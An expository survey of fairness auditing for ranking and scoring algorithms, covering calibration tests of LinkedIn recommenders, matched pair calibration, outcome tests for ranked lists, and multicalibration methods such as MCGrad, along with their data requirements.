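When an algorithm gives an opportunity to everyone above a threshold, the marginal candidates are those just above it. The auditor usually can't check candidates just below it, because they didn't get the opportunity and so have no outcomes. Errors far from the threshold don't change anyone's treatment as long as higher scores go with better outcomes. In a ranking, however, a slightly different score can move a candidate up or down anywhere on the list, so every score is a margin. Comparing the groups' marginal outcomes at every score is therefore the same as testing between-group calibration.

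### Half a place on People You May Know

Yu and Saint-Jacques applied the test to a version of People You May Know, LinkedIn's page of suggested connections, that the company has since retired. Women had better outcomes than men in the same score bins, and the gap remained in the regressions. The model was underestimating women. (In InstaJob, the job-notification algorithm, it was men whom the model underestimated.)

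Correcting the scores may leave the order of a page unchanged, so a gap in outcomes doesn't show how much anyone lost. Yu and Saint-Jacques therefore replaced each score with the outcome the regression predicted and ranked the candidates again. Women moved up by an average of 0.43 places and members of unknown gender by 0.34, while men moved down by 0.37.

An average change of less than half a place can include some candidates who move several places if many others don't move. Yu and Saint-Jacques also re-ranked only the candidates whom viewers had seen, so their figure leaves out any women who scored too low to appear.

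### Competing on one viewer's page

This audit pooled the pages of all viewers, whereas candidates compete only with the others on the same page. Pooling can give the wrong answer, as Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, show with an example of two viewers and two groups of items, blue and orange. These positions of the relevant items fit the averages they give:

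| | Blue items | Orange items |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent viewer | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Casual viewer | 6, 7 | 8 |
| Average position | 4.7 | 4.3 |

On each viewer's list, every blue item is above every orange one, yet the orange items have the better average position. More of the blue items are relevant to the casual viewer, and the system is poor at finding relevant items for her, perhaps because it has less data about her.

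Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. In a well-known case, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, women had a slight advantage within departments, but men had a higher overall admission rate because they applied to departments that admitted a larger share of their applicants.

Prost and colleagues study ranking positions rather than calibration, and ask whether relevant items from different groups are placed equally high. They prove that the overall gap between groups combines the gap within each viewer's own list, how well the system ranks relevant items for the viewers each group appeals to, and how many relevant items compete for the top of those viewers' lists. A group that appeals mainly to people with broad interests will have lower average positions, because more items are relevant to those people.

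Comparing items only within each list would solve this problem, but it requires feedback on more than one item per list, which sites often lack. Prost and colleagues instead reweight the data so that both groups have the same mix of viewers, for example by country and level of activity. In 160 simulations, the pooled gap differed from the true within-list gap by an average of 4.0 percentage points, while the reweighted estimate differed by 0.9. On a real recommender, reweighting reversed the result, and the group that had seemed disadvantaged had better positions among comparable viewers. However, they chose which viewer characteristics to match based on their experience with the product, and a different choice could have produced a different gap.

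Calibration curves can mislead in the same way. *Matched Pair Calibration for Ranking Fairness* (Korevaar, McConnell and colleagues, 2023) simulates a site with two types of item and two kinds of query, where a query is one request for a ranked list. The table applies the paper's settings to items with a score of 0.4. The item counts are one mix that makes the pooled rates equal.

| | Type 1 items relevant | Type 2 items relevant |
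|---|---|---|
| First kind of query | 60 of 100 (60%) | 264 of 600 (44%) |
| Second kind of query | 180 of 500 (36%) | 56 of 200 (28%) |
| All queries | 240 of 600 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |

In both kinds of query, type 1 items are relevant more often than type 2 items with the same score, so they should rank higher than they do. An auditor who pooled the queries would miss this, because they would find that 40% of each type is relevant and conclude that the score is calibrated within groups.

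Pooling can also produce a gap between groups when no candidate is ranked too low. Suppose the People You May Know model underestimated how likely some viewers were to connect because they connect with almost anyone, and women appeared on these viewers' pages more often than men. Women would then have better outcomes than men with the same score, even if the candidates on every page were in the right order. The regression controlled for the candidate's score and gender but not for the viewer, so it can't rule this out.

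### Matched pair calibration

Korevaar and colleagues, nearly all of them at Meta, propose comparing only items that nearly tied on the same list. To test whether a ranker undervalues group $g$, the auditor finds every pair in which item $i$ belongs to $g$, item $j$ does not, and $j$'s score is higher by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$. If $M$ is the set of these pairs across all lists, the measure is the average difference in outcomes:

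$$\mathrm{MPC}_\varepsilon(g)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}(y_i-y_j),\qquad 0\le s_j-s_i\le\varepsilon.$$

Since $j$'s score is always equal to or slightly higher than $i$'s, $j$ should do at least as well as $i$ on average. If $i$ does clearly better, the ranker is scoring group $g$ too low. In the simulation, among pairs tied at 0.4, type 1 does better by 16 percentage points in the first kind of query and by 8 in the second, although the pooled curves are identical.

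A theorem connects the measure to the site's own goal. Suppose the site wants good outcomes near the top of each list, so it tries to maximize a weighted sum of outcomes, with larger weights for higher positions. By the theorem, adding a small bonus $\alpha$ to every score in group $g$ will raise the expected sum if the expected value of the measure is positive for every $\varepsilon$ below $\alpha$.

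The bonus never changes the order within a group. It can only move an item from $g$ above an item from outside $g$ that scored less than $\alpha$ higher, so a series of such swaps turns the old ranking into the new one. The gain from each swap is the difference between the two positions' weights multiplied by the expected difference between the two outcomes, and both differences are positive.

The proof relies on two strong assumptions. First, the group must be undervalued at every small difference in score, not just on average. Korevaar and colleagues think this will often hold in practice. Second, the difference between two items' outcomes may depend only on the difference between their scores, not on who the viewer is or how high the scores are. They acknowledge that this is a real restriction, and their simulation violates it, since type 1's lead at the same score is twice as large in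 one kind of query as in the other. Giving type 1 items a bonus still improved the simulated rankings and reduced the measure to zero. It also made the pooled scores miscalibrated, so an auditor who insisted on pooled calibration would have rejected the better ranking.

Exact ties are rare, so the auditor has to choose $\varepsilon$. A larger value gives more pairs and a more precise estimate, but it includes pairs that aren't close. Korevaar and colleagues recommend using only as many of the closest pairs as a reliable test needs. One item can appear in several pairs, which makes the pairs dependent, so the auditor must account for this in the standard errors. If viewers pay much less attention to lower positions, the auditor can keep only pairs in adjacent positions.

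The test on real data used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with genres as the groups. Korevaar and colleagues trained a simple model on the earliest 80% of the ratings and ranked the rest for each user. Users rated documentaries much higher than their scores implied, on average 0.278 above other films with the same or slightly higher scores. Adding a bonus to documentaries' scores reduced this gap to 0.006, and an equal penalty raised it to 0.507.

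They then calibrated the scores separately for each genre, using the same ratings on which they were testing them. This favours calibration, yet documentaries still had a gap of 0.066, and the gap for musicals and thrillers grew. So calibration by group doesn't guarantee fair treatment within each list, even with the best possible fit. However, the usual measure of ranking quality, which gives the most credit for good items near the top, was 0.9590 before calibration and 0.9595 after, a difference within the margin of error.

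Korevaar and colleagues argue that matched-pair tests suit rankings, which depend on an item's value relative to its rivals. Ordinary calibration remains the right test when a score is compared with a fixed standard, as in a loan decision. A site that adds up different outcomes needs both tests.

### Auditing without the scores

Outside auditors seldom see scores, and even a company's own staff may be unable to reconstruct the data behind an old ranking. *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists* (Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu, 2021) presents a test that requires only the order of the candidates, their groups and their outcomes.

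Suppose that whenever a woman is first and a man second, the women succeed 20% of the time and the men 25%. The site could do better by swapping them every time, so it can't be ranking purely by expected outcome. An unbiased ranking must therefore satisfy

$$E[Y_a-Y_b\mid G=g]\ge 0$$

whenever position $a$ is above position $b$, for every arrangement $g$ of groups on the list. It is enough to check neighbouring positions, because the other inequalities follow from these. A list of 30 candidates from two groups can still have about a billion arrangements, so Roth and colleagues look only at the groups of the two neighbours.

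Higher positions also attract more attention, which can make a badly ranked candidate look successful. If an experiment that randomizes the order has shown that moving up one place raises outcomes by a factor of $1+\gamma$, the auditor can multiply the lower candidate's outcome by that factor before comparing the two candidates.

Roth and colleagues tried the test on about 193,000 jobs from InstaJob, for which they had the scores and so could check the test's result. They ranked up to 11 notified candidates for each job by score. Men had better average outcomes than the women ranked directly above them in all ten pairs of adjacent positions, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. Checking against the scores confirmed that the model was underestimating men.

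A ranking that passes this test may still be biased. If first-place women would normally beat second-place men by 5 points, a bias that reduces their lead to 3 points won't violate any inequality. Roth and colleagues prove that no test could do better with the same information, because whenever all the inequalities hold, some unbiased ranker could have produced the data. Longer lists help because neighbours tend to be closer in quality. An auditor who has the scores can identify the near ties and require equal outcomes instead of an inequality, which is why matched pairs can detect smaller biases. Korevaar and colleagues see value in using both tests, because the inequality test also covers pairs that were not close.

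Neither test is possible without outcomes. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (Behzad, Devic and colleagues, 2026) studied the tool that recruiters use to find candidates, but the researchers had no outcome data. They worked without LinkedIn's permission, through a basic recruiter account that costs $170 a month. In early 2025 they ran 78 searches from New York, many of them on five consecutive days, and collected the rankings of about 26,000 candidates. The genders they inferred from first names matched their own manual labels 95% of the time. Their inferences about race matched only 72% of the time, even with just two categories, so the gender results are much more reliable.

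In 2019, LinkedIn reported that it adjusts its candidate rankings so that, at any cut-off, women's share of the top candidates is as close as rounding allows to their share of everyone the search returns. According to LinkedIn, this raised the less well represented gender's share of the top 100 from about 77% of its expected level to 99%.

Behzad and colleagues found a larger shortfall. In nearly all the specific searches they examined, women were underrepresented in the first 25 places, which matter most because recruiters start at the top. The gap shrank further down the list and had almost disappeared by about the hundredth place.

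Some shortfall at the top is unavoidable. If 30% of the candidates are women, a proportional first page of 25 would include 7.5 women. With eight women, men have 68% of the places instead of 70%, which is 97% of their expected share. Even the best possible page therefore falls short of LinkedIn's 99%. Behzad and colleagues subtracted the best attainable result at each cut-off and still found women clearly underrepresented at the very top.

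The auditors repeated the searches and found that women dropped out of the top 25 and top 50 from one day to another more often than men, by about 7 percentage points. They couldn't tell whether a candidate had disappeared because someone hired her or because the algorithm had reshuffled the list.

This evidence concerns representation, not calibration. Women might be scarce at the top because the model underestimates them, or because it correctly predicts that recruiters will get fewer replies from them. Only data on outcomes could distinguish these explanations. The audit can show that the rankings fall short of what LinkedIn said in 2019, though the company may have changed its method since then. Behzad and colleagues ask LinkedIn to give auditors direct access to the search system, documentation of how it ranks, better demographic data and test accounts that real recruiters can't see.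 They don't ask for outcomes, which outsiders would need to run the test of Roth and colleagues.

### Closing the gap in People Also Viewed

LinkedIn's staff have data on scores, outcomes and, for many members, gender. *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn* describes how they used this data to test People Also Viewed, a list of related profiles shown beside the profile a member is reading. Women got better outcomes than men with the same score, and the gap was 13.3%.

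The team first looked for a cause. Women made up 45% of the recommended members, so a shortage of data about them was an unlikely explanation. Nor did the model use any input that the team considered unjustified. When the team had a decision tree divide the cases into groups with large and small errors, gender was among the first things on which it split. The team then tried to close the gap in several ways:

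| Method | Uses gender | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| No change | No | 13.3% |
| Fill in missing data with overall averages | No | 13.2% |
| Add many general features of members | No | 13.1% |
| Select features automatically, two methods | No | 11.8% and 10.7% |
| Fill in missing data with each gender's averages | Yes | 8.4% |
| Add gender as an input to the model | Yes | 2.8% |
| Correct the finished scores separately by gender | Yes | 0% |

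The last method, from DiCiccio and colleagues, replaces a woman's score with the average outcome of women who had that score, and does the same for men. This correction is designed to bring the gap to zero on past data, so LinkedIn's live experiment is better evidence that it works. The gap also shrank there, and members took 2% more actions on profiles, such as clicking on a recommended one.

Higher scores for women also meant that more people would see their profiles, which could have exposed them to harassment. LinkedIn therefore compared how women responded to people who contacted them with and without the correction. Women accepted 23.4% of connection requests with the correction and 20.3% without it, and they rarely reported requests as unwanted in either case, at about the same rate. They replied to a slightly smaller share of messages with the correction, 30.6% compared with 31.3%.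 LinkedIn calls the comparison approximate because the same woman could have a corrected score on one visitor's page and an uncorrected score on another's.

### The dispute over using group data

After this correction, a man and a woman whom the original model scored equally get different scores because of their gender. LinkedIn answers that equal treatment means equally accurate scores for everyone, and that the original model's scores were less accurate for women. On this view, the correction removes a difference in treatment.

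*An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reviews the disagreement over whether to collect group data at all. Discrimination law is ambiguous about using such data in models, even just to audit them, and some researchers argue that collecting it can harm people even when the intention is good. Other researchers describe cases in which an algorithm can't be made fair without it.

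Hsu and colleagues suggest treating access to group data as a matter of degree. A company might have no group data, a small sample from volunteers for testing, enough to train a model, or a label for every person it scores. It can measure how much more data would improve fairness before deciding whether to collect it. They compared nearly 400 combinations of models and methods on ten datasets and found that between-group calibration was hard to achieve without group data. Methods that used group data in training, but didn't require a group label for each new person, offered a considerably better compromise between fairness and accuracy.

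LinkedIn distinguishes between measuring a gap between genders and correcting it. To protect privacy, a company can randomly change some of the gender labels and still estimate the gap, because it knows how often it changed them. LinkedIn won't use these labels to correct scores, because it would knowingly give the wrong score to everyone whose label had changed.

The success of People Also Viewed may not carry over to organizations that buy their models from vendors. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reports a test of six ways to adjust student-risk scores after the model has produced them, under the limits that colleges face when a vendor controls the model. On the records of 42,138 students, none brought consistent gains, and improvements for one group came with new gaps for another.

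## Choosing the groups and correcting the scores: multicalibration

LinkedIn corrected People Also Viewed separately for women and men, and the gap between them closed. But scores can be right on average for each gender and still be badly wrong for young women. Suppose a job site divides its members into four cells of equal size, and that these shares apply for a job when notified:

| | Young | Older |
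|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Men | 0.3 | 0.7 |

A model that gives everyone a score of 0.5 is calibrated for women, men, young members and older members, because half of each group applies. But it is wrong by 0.2 for every combination of gender and age. LinkedIn's correction by gender would leave every score at 0.5, and so would a similar correction by age.

### Calibration in every group of a collection

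The remedy that Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed is to choose a large collection of groups, which may overlap, and require approximate calibration in all of them at once. Let $x_i$ be person $i$'s score and $p_i$ the probability of the outcome given everything the model could know about her. For a tolerance $\alpha$, *multicalibration* requires

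$$\Big|\,v-\mathbb{E}[\,p_i \mid i\in S,\ x_i=v\,]\Big|\le\alpha$$

for every group $S$ in the collection and every score $v$. With a tolerance of 0.05, between 35% and 45% of the women with a score of 0.4 must have the outcome, and so must between 35% and 45% of the young women with that score, if both groups are in the collection. The definition lets the scores of a share $\alpha$ of each group be wrong, because some scores are so rare within a group that nobody could check them.

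*Multiaccuracy* is a weaker condition. It requires only that each group's average score be close to its average outcome:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,x_i-p_i \mid i\in S\,]\Big|\le\alpha.$$

Suppose everyone in a group has a 50% chance of the outcome, and a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half a score of 0. The group's average score is right, so the model is multiaccurate for this group, but every individual score is as far from 50% as possible. Multicalibration rules this out because it would require everyone in the group with a score of 1 to have the outcome, and only half of them do.

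Both formulas measure the error relative to the group. Later work, including *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), often multiplies a group's error by the group's share of the population instead. If a group makes up 2% of the population and all its scores are 0.3 too low, its error on this scale is 0.006, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. The meaning of "multicalibrated to within 0.01" therefore depends on which scale is used.

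### Correcting one group at a time

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also gave an algorithm that turns any set of scores into multicalibrated ones. Without the refinements they need for their proofs, it works like this:

1. Start from an existing model's scores, or from 0.5 for everyone, and divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow score levels.
2. For each group in the collection and each score level, compare the average score with the average outcome. Skip combinations that contain too few people.
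3. If the two averages differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that combination, without letting any score leave the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until every difference is within the tolerance. Then give everyone at the same level that level's average score.

The site must also score people who weren't in the data. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) describes doing this by saving the corrections as a list and applying them one at a time to each new person's score. The order matters because each correction applies only to people whose scores are at a certain level after the earlier corrections.

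If the collection contains only women, men, young members and older members, the algorithm stops immediately on the four cells, because 0.5 is correct for all of these groups. Adding one more group, young women, is enough to correct everyone:

| Correction | Young women | Older women | Young men | Older men | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Young women: +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
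| Women with a score of 0.5: −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Young members with a score of 0.5: −0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Men with a score of 0.5: +0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 |

Once the young women have moved to 0.7, the only women left at 0.5 are older, so their error becomes visible even though nobody listed older women as a group. The same thing then happens to young men and older men.

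### Why the corrections come to an end

Because the groups overlap, correcting the scores of one can miscalibrate those of another. For example, lowering young people's scores also lowers young women's, which may leave women's scores too low. It isn't obvious that the algorithm will ever stop making such corrections.

The proof that it stops uses the mean squared error in the last column. Suppose a correction adds $a$ to the scores of $n$ people out of $N$, where $a$ is exactly the average of $p_i-x_i$ among them. The sum of squared errors falls by

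$$\sum_i\Big[(p_i-x_i)^2-(p_i-x_i-a)^2\Big]=2a\sum_i(p_i-x_i)-na^2=2na^2-na^2=na^2.$$

If a share $g=n/N$ of people have their scores changed by $a$, the mean squared error falls by $ga^2$. In the example, each correction moves the scores of a quarter of the members by 0.2, so the error falls by $0.25\times0.04=0.01$. Keeping scores between 0 and 1 cannot increase the error, since the true probabilities are in that range too.

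If everyone starts at 0.5, the mean squared error starts at no more than 0.25, and it can't fall below zero. If every correction moves at least 1% of people by at least 0.05, each one reduces the error by at least 0.000025, so there can be no more than 10,000 corrections. A real site has to estimate $a$ from a sample and will get it slightly wrong. Each correction then reduces the error a little less, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the algorithm still stops if the estimates are accurate enough.

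The argument also shows that multicalibration doesn't require sacrificing accuracy, at least as measured by squared error, because every exact correction reduces that error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that if multicalibrating a model changes its scores a lot, the new scores are more accurate than the old ones.

### Which groups to include

Nobody can require calibration for every possible group, since, as Hu pointed out, only a perfect model would achieve it. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate the problem with a forecast for ten winter days in two cities, made a year ahead. The forecast gives each day an 80% chance of rain in city A and a 20% chance in city B. It then rains on eight days in city A and two in city B. The mayor of city A complains that her two sunny days were just as sunny as city B's, so the forecast shouldn't have given them a higher chance of rain. But nobody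 could have known a year earlier which two days would be sunny.

They therefore limit the collection to groups that someone could identify from the available data before knowing the outcomes, but want it to be as rich as possible within that limit. It might contain every group that a combination of four attributes can define, or every group that a small decision tree can pick out. The groups don't need to involve race or gender. A collection of every group defined by two attributes would include southern applicants with steady incomes. The bank that scored by neighborhood alone turned these applicants away, although they were as likely to repay as northern ones. Their scores would violate multicalibration because they were scored 0.3 but had a default rate of 10%.

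But the bank would have to know its applicants' incomes. If it records only race and neighborhood, multicalibration can't protect groups that can't be identified from those two facts. Like any form of calibration, it also can't correct for biased records of the outcome.

Tay-Sachs disease is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. Multicalibration requires a company that predicts the disease from a genetic test to look for other facts that distinguish higher-risk from lower-risk people, both inside and outside that group. The company should not give all Ashkenazi customers the same high score. Unlike equalizing error rates, multicalibration also doesn't require it to lower their scores just to bring their false positive rate down to everyone else's, and it should not do so.

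Multicalibration falls between two simpler approaches. The first checks each value of each attribute separately, such as women, men, young and old, and fails on the four cells. The second requires a correct score for every complete combination of attributes. That would be ideal, but 20 yes-or-no attributes have 1,048,576 combinations, so a site with a million past cases would average about one case per combination. If the site instead uses every group defined by one to four of the 20 attributes, it has 87,440 groups, many of them large enough to check.

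This partly answers Hu's objection about Emily, whose score of 8 corresponded to different rates in her different groups. If the collection included white people, women, 20-year-olds and white women aged 20, the rate at her score would have to be close to 80% in all of them. The objection still applies to any group outside the collection, and those may include the right group for judging Emily.

### Searching a large collection

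The algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the number of groups, so checking 87,440 groups takes much more computing than checking four. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a site can avoid this if it has a learning method that finds patterns in the groups efficiently. The site uses the method to predict where the current scores are too high or too low, instead of checking groups one by one. LinkedIn's team did something similar with its decision tree for People Also Viewed.

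No shortcut works for every collection of groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibrating is as hard as *weak agnostic learning*, which means finding a rule that predicts labels slightly better than chance whenever some rule in a given class predicts them well. Computer scientists believe such learning is infeasible for many rich classes of rules.

The number of groups has much less effect on the amount of data needed. In the same paper's bounds, the required sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from 4 groups to 87,440 multiplies the sample size by about eight at most.

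### Small groups and reused data

The size of the smallest group matters far more. Suppose a site has 10,000 past cases and one group makes up 1% of them. If the group's 100 members are spread evenly over ten score levels, each level has only ten. At a level where the true rate is 50%, the rate observed among ten people will typically differ from the true rate by about 16 percentage points. An algorithm that treated such differences as errors would adjust the scores to fit noise, and with 87,440 groups and ten levels, it could do so for any of 874,400 combinations of group and level.

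Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore consider only groups above a minimum share of the population. Under their bound, lowering the minimum from 10% to 1% requires a sample about 32 times as large. The guarantee is therefore weakest for people with rare combinations of attributes, and a site that relies on it should at least publish which groups were too small to check.

Even when the groups are large, an algorithm that keeps using the same data may, after many rounds, fit the scores to quirks of the sample and fail on new cases. Each correction can change who belongs to a combination such as "women with a score of 0.5", so each new comparison depends on the results of earlier ones. Using a fresh sample for each round would solve this but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues reduced the amount needed with a technique from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current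 average score for a combination and receives an estimate of the true rate only if that average is clearly wrong. This reveals so little about the sample that the algorithm can't easily overfit to it.

The standard methods need cases with known outcomes, which can be scarce. A job site may know that some members were hired, because they reported it, but not know what happened to the rest. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (Futami and Ishida, 2026) shows how to test and correct scores in such situations. Suppose the site knows from a survey that 10% of all members are hired. If women with a score of 0.2 make up 4% of the known hires and 2% of all members, their hiring rate is $0.1\times0.04/0.02=0.2$, which matches their score. The calculation assumes that the known hires are representative of all hires. If women were more likely than men to report a new job, it would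 overstate the women's hiring rate.

### When ordinary training is enough

In the standard approach, cases used to correct a model can't also be used to train it, so a team must ask whether it would do better to train on everything and skip the correction. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison of these options in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* They ran about 40,000 experiments with ten models, from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters, on eight datasets of tables, images and text. They tried several collections of groups on each dataset. One group, for example, was college-educated people over 40. When they applied no correction, they used the data they would have set aside for it to train the model.

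Models that were well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated within groups too. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) notes that on some tasks, even a method that ignores groups gave better multicalibration than setting data aside for a group-by-group correction. This method, isotonic regression, fits a single table that converts everybody's raw scores to outcome rates, with higher scores never getting lower rates. So it makes sense to test a model's calibration within groups before deciding to correct it, and to try a simple conversion before a group-by-group correction.

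Accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model needs correcting. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, simulated data in which the outcome depended on gender, ethnicity and five other variables, and repeated the simulation 50 times. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, often predicted more accurately than a linear model but had larger average errors for particular groups. Linear models can do well on group errors because, if a linear regression includes an indicator for women, least squares makes women's average error in the training data zero. The linear model's errors for groups grew when Ye and Li removed the indicators for gender and ethnicity. They also found that correcting for too long can make predictions less accurate.

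### MCGrad at Meta

A year after Hansen and colleagues' comparison, engineers at Meta reported far better results from a different algorithm, MCGrad. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write in *MCGRAD* that multicalibration had seen little use in industry, partly because engineers struggle to say which groups deserve protection. With MCGrad, an engineer lists features, such as age and country, instead of naming groups, and the algorithm searches for the groups.

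MCGrad does this with gradient-boosted decision trees, a common method in which each small tree corrects the errors left by the previous ones. The trees can use both the listed features and the model's current score, so one tree can isolate, for example, Canadian users over 50 with scores between 0.2 and 0.3, and shift their scores if those are too high or too low on average. These shifts change which users have which scores, so MCGrad trains a new set of trees starting from the new scores. It repeats this until another round no longer improves predictions on held-out data. If the first round doesn't help, it leaves the model unchanged.

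Globus-Harris and Livni Navon explain mathematically why the current score has to be an input. If the trees can only shift all scores in a group by the same amount, the result is only multiaccurate. Multicalibration also requires shifts limited to people in a certain range of scores. The proof assumes that each round finds nearly the best available correction, which ordinary tree software doesn't guarantee. The four cells are a hard case for this software because it chooses one split at a time, and neither gender nor age reveals any error on its own. Only chance variation in the data would lead it to make the first split.

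Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets with between 11,000 and 3.2 million cases, starting from the same simple model each time. They measured how strong the evidence of miscalibration was in the worst group. The table shows the average reduction in this measure for a very large collection of automatically generated groups and for fewer than 15 groups chosen in advance.

| Method | Automatically generated groups | Groups chosen in advance |
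|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| A single set of trees given the groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm | 1.4% | 36% |

For the groups chosen in advance, MCGrad beat the next best method by only a small margin and came first on only five of the 11 datasets. But the two other group-based methods received these groups as inputs, while MCGrad received only the features that defined them. Repeating the rounds was important, because with a single round the measure more than doubled on six datasets.

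Tax and colleagues say that their findings contradict Hansen and colleagues' observation that isotonic regression is often competitive. But the two teams asked somewhat different questions. Hansen and colleagues let the uncorrected model train on all the data, so their comparison included any loss from setting data aside for correction, whereas Tax and colleagues compared every method with the same starting model. Tax and colleagues' measure also reflects the strength of the evidence for an error rather than its size, so a small error in a huge group can count for more than a large error in a small one.

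MCGrad's use in Meta's products is the best evidence that it works in practice. On one platform, engineers ran live experiments with 27 models that used Platt scaling, which converts everyone's scores with the same S-shaped curve. Replacing it with MCGrad gave significantly better results for 24 of the models, and Meta switched those models to MCGrad. On another platform, Tax and colleagues compared 120 production models with and without MCGrad on test data. Overall calibration improved for 86% of the models, and the typical model's calibration error fell by about half. Precision and recall, which measure how well a model picks out the positive cases, improved together for about 77%.

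A later test of 65 models also found improvements for most, but calibration error rose by at least 26% in the worst tenth. The team examined a sample of the models that got worse and found that most of the failures came from engineers' mistakes, such as training on one population and testing on another. A change in users' behavior could have the same effect, and Tax and colleagues warn that MCGrad may do harm when the data change after training.

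These production results cover accuracy and overall calibration, but Tax and colleagues don't report whether Meta's models became better calibrated for women, older people or any other group of users. The results on public datasets show that MCGrad can reduce errors within groups. The experience at Meta shows that a company can also use it on hundreds of models, at more than a million predictions per second, and usually improve them.

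### How much data multicalibration needs

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* gives the number of cases that the best possible algorithm needs in the worst case. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, ordinary calibration needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases, because giving everyone the average outcome is enough and an average is easy to estimate. Multicalibration needs roughly $1/\varepsilon^3$, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of four. The known guarantee for the original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues is about $1/\varepsilon^7$, so halving the error could take 128 times as much.

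The third factor of $1/\varepsilon$ comes from having to tell many kinds of people apart. In the hardest case there are about $1/\varepsilon$ kinds, each with a slightly different rate, and the groups overlap so that giving several kinds the same score would violate the condition for some group. The model therefore has to estimate every kind's rate to within about $\varepsilon$, which takes $1/\varepsilon^2$ cases for each.

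With a short, fixed list of groups, the amount of data needed again scales as $1/\varepsilon^2$. Ten overlapping groups divide people into at most $2^{10}=1{,}024$ cells, and the site can use each cell's average outcome as the score for everyone in it. The data needed still grows in proportion to the number of cells, so this is practical only if the list is short.

These bounds apply to a single predicted average, but a hospital might want to predict how long patients will stay, how much their stays vary, and how often a few very long stays distort the average. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows that multicalibrating three linked predictions like these needs about $1/\varepsilon^5$ cases, so halving the error takes 32 times as much data.

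The algorithms that first achieved $1/\varepsilon^3$ had to go through the groups one by one, and they gave random scores, so the same patient could get a different score each time a hospital ran the model. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, reports that Noarov and Roth removed the randomness earlier that year. His own algorithm also avoids listing the groups, by using a learning method that finds the group that best fits any given pattern of errors. It needs about $d/\varepsilon^3$ cases, where $d$ measures how flexible the collection of groups is, while going through the groups one by one takes about $1/\varepsilon^3+d/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=100$ and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 100,000 cases compared with 11,000. Okoroafor proves that for sufficiently flexible collections, no algorithm that relies on this kind of learning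 method can avoid needing the extra cases.

Okoroafor also concludes that, for some collections of groups, producing a multicalibrated model is easier than measuring how far someone else's model is from being multicalibrated. The auditor must find the group whose errors, added up over all score levels, are largest. The scores may be too high at one level and too low at the next, so a direct search has to try every pattern of highs and lows, and 20 levels give more than a million patterns. Okoroafor proves that, if a widely held belief in computer science is true, no efficient method can get even close to the answer in all cases. A regulator can still test any list of groups it chooses, but it may be unable to certify that no other group in a rich collection has a large error.

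### Predicting one case at a time

All these bounds assume that future cases resemble past ones. If a site's users keep changing, a better choice may be a method that predicts one case at a time and adjusts after each outcome, with no assumption about what comes next. Researchers call this the *online* setting, and they measure the total error over $T$ cases. For each score, they take the difference between the sum of the predictions and the sum of the outcomes, then add up the absolute values of these differences.

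Even a forecaster who knew every true probability would accumulate some error. If she rounds her predictions to $m$ different scores, the rounding error adds up to about $T/m$ over $T$ cases. Each score is used about $T/m$ times, so by chance the outcomes at that score differ from their expected total by about $\sqrt{T/m}$, or $\sqrt{mT}$ summed over all $m$ scores. The two errors are equal when $m=T^{1/3}$, and each is then about $T^{2/3}$. For a million cases, she would use 100 different scores, and each source would contribute a total error of around 10,000, or about 0.01 per case.

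In ordinary calibration, a forecaster can slightly reduce her calibration error by misreporting probabilities. If it has rained on more than 40% of the days to which she gave a 40% chance, she can offset the excess by saying 40% on a day when the true chance is 38%. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) proves that, under multicalibration, such misreporting can't make the total error over $T$ cases grow more slowly than $T^{2/3}$. Three groups are enough to prove this: predictions well above the true probability, predictions well below it, and predictions close to it. Since each group must be calibrated separately, the forecaster can't use errors in one to cancel errors in another. Known algorithms achieve $T^{2/3}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so there is little room for improvement. At this rate, reducing the error per case by a factor of ten takes a thousand times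 as many cases.

These three groups depend on the prediction itself. If the groups depend only on facts about the person, such as age and gender, and their number is fixed, the site can run a separate calibration method for each combination of groups. The total error then grows no faster than for ordinary calibration, though it may be many times larger if there are many combinations. The proof that multicalibration is harder than ordinary calibration for groups of this kind relies on a collection of groups that grows slowly with the number of cases.

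## When serving by calibrated scores gives the best outcome

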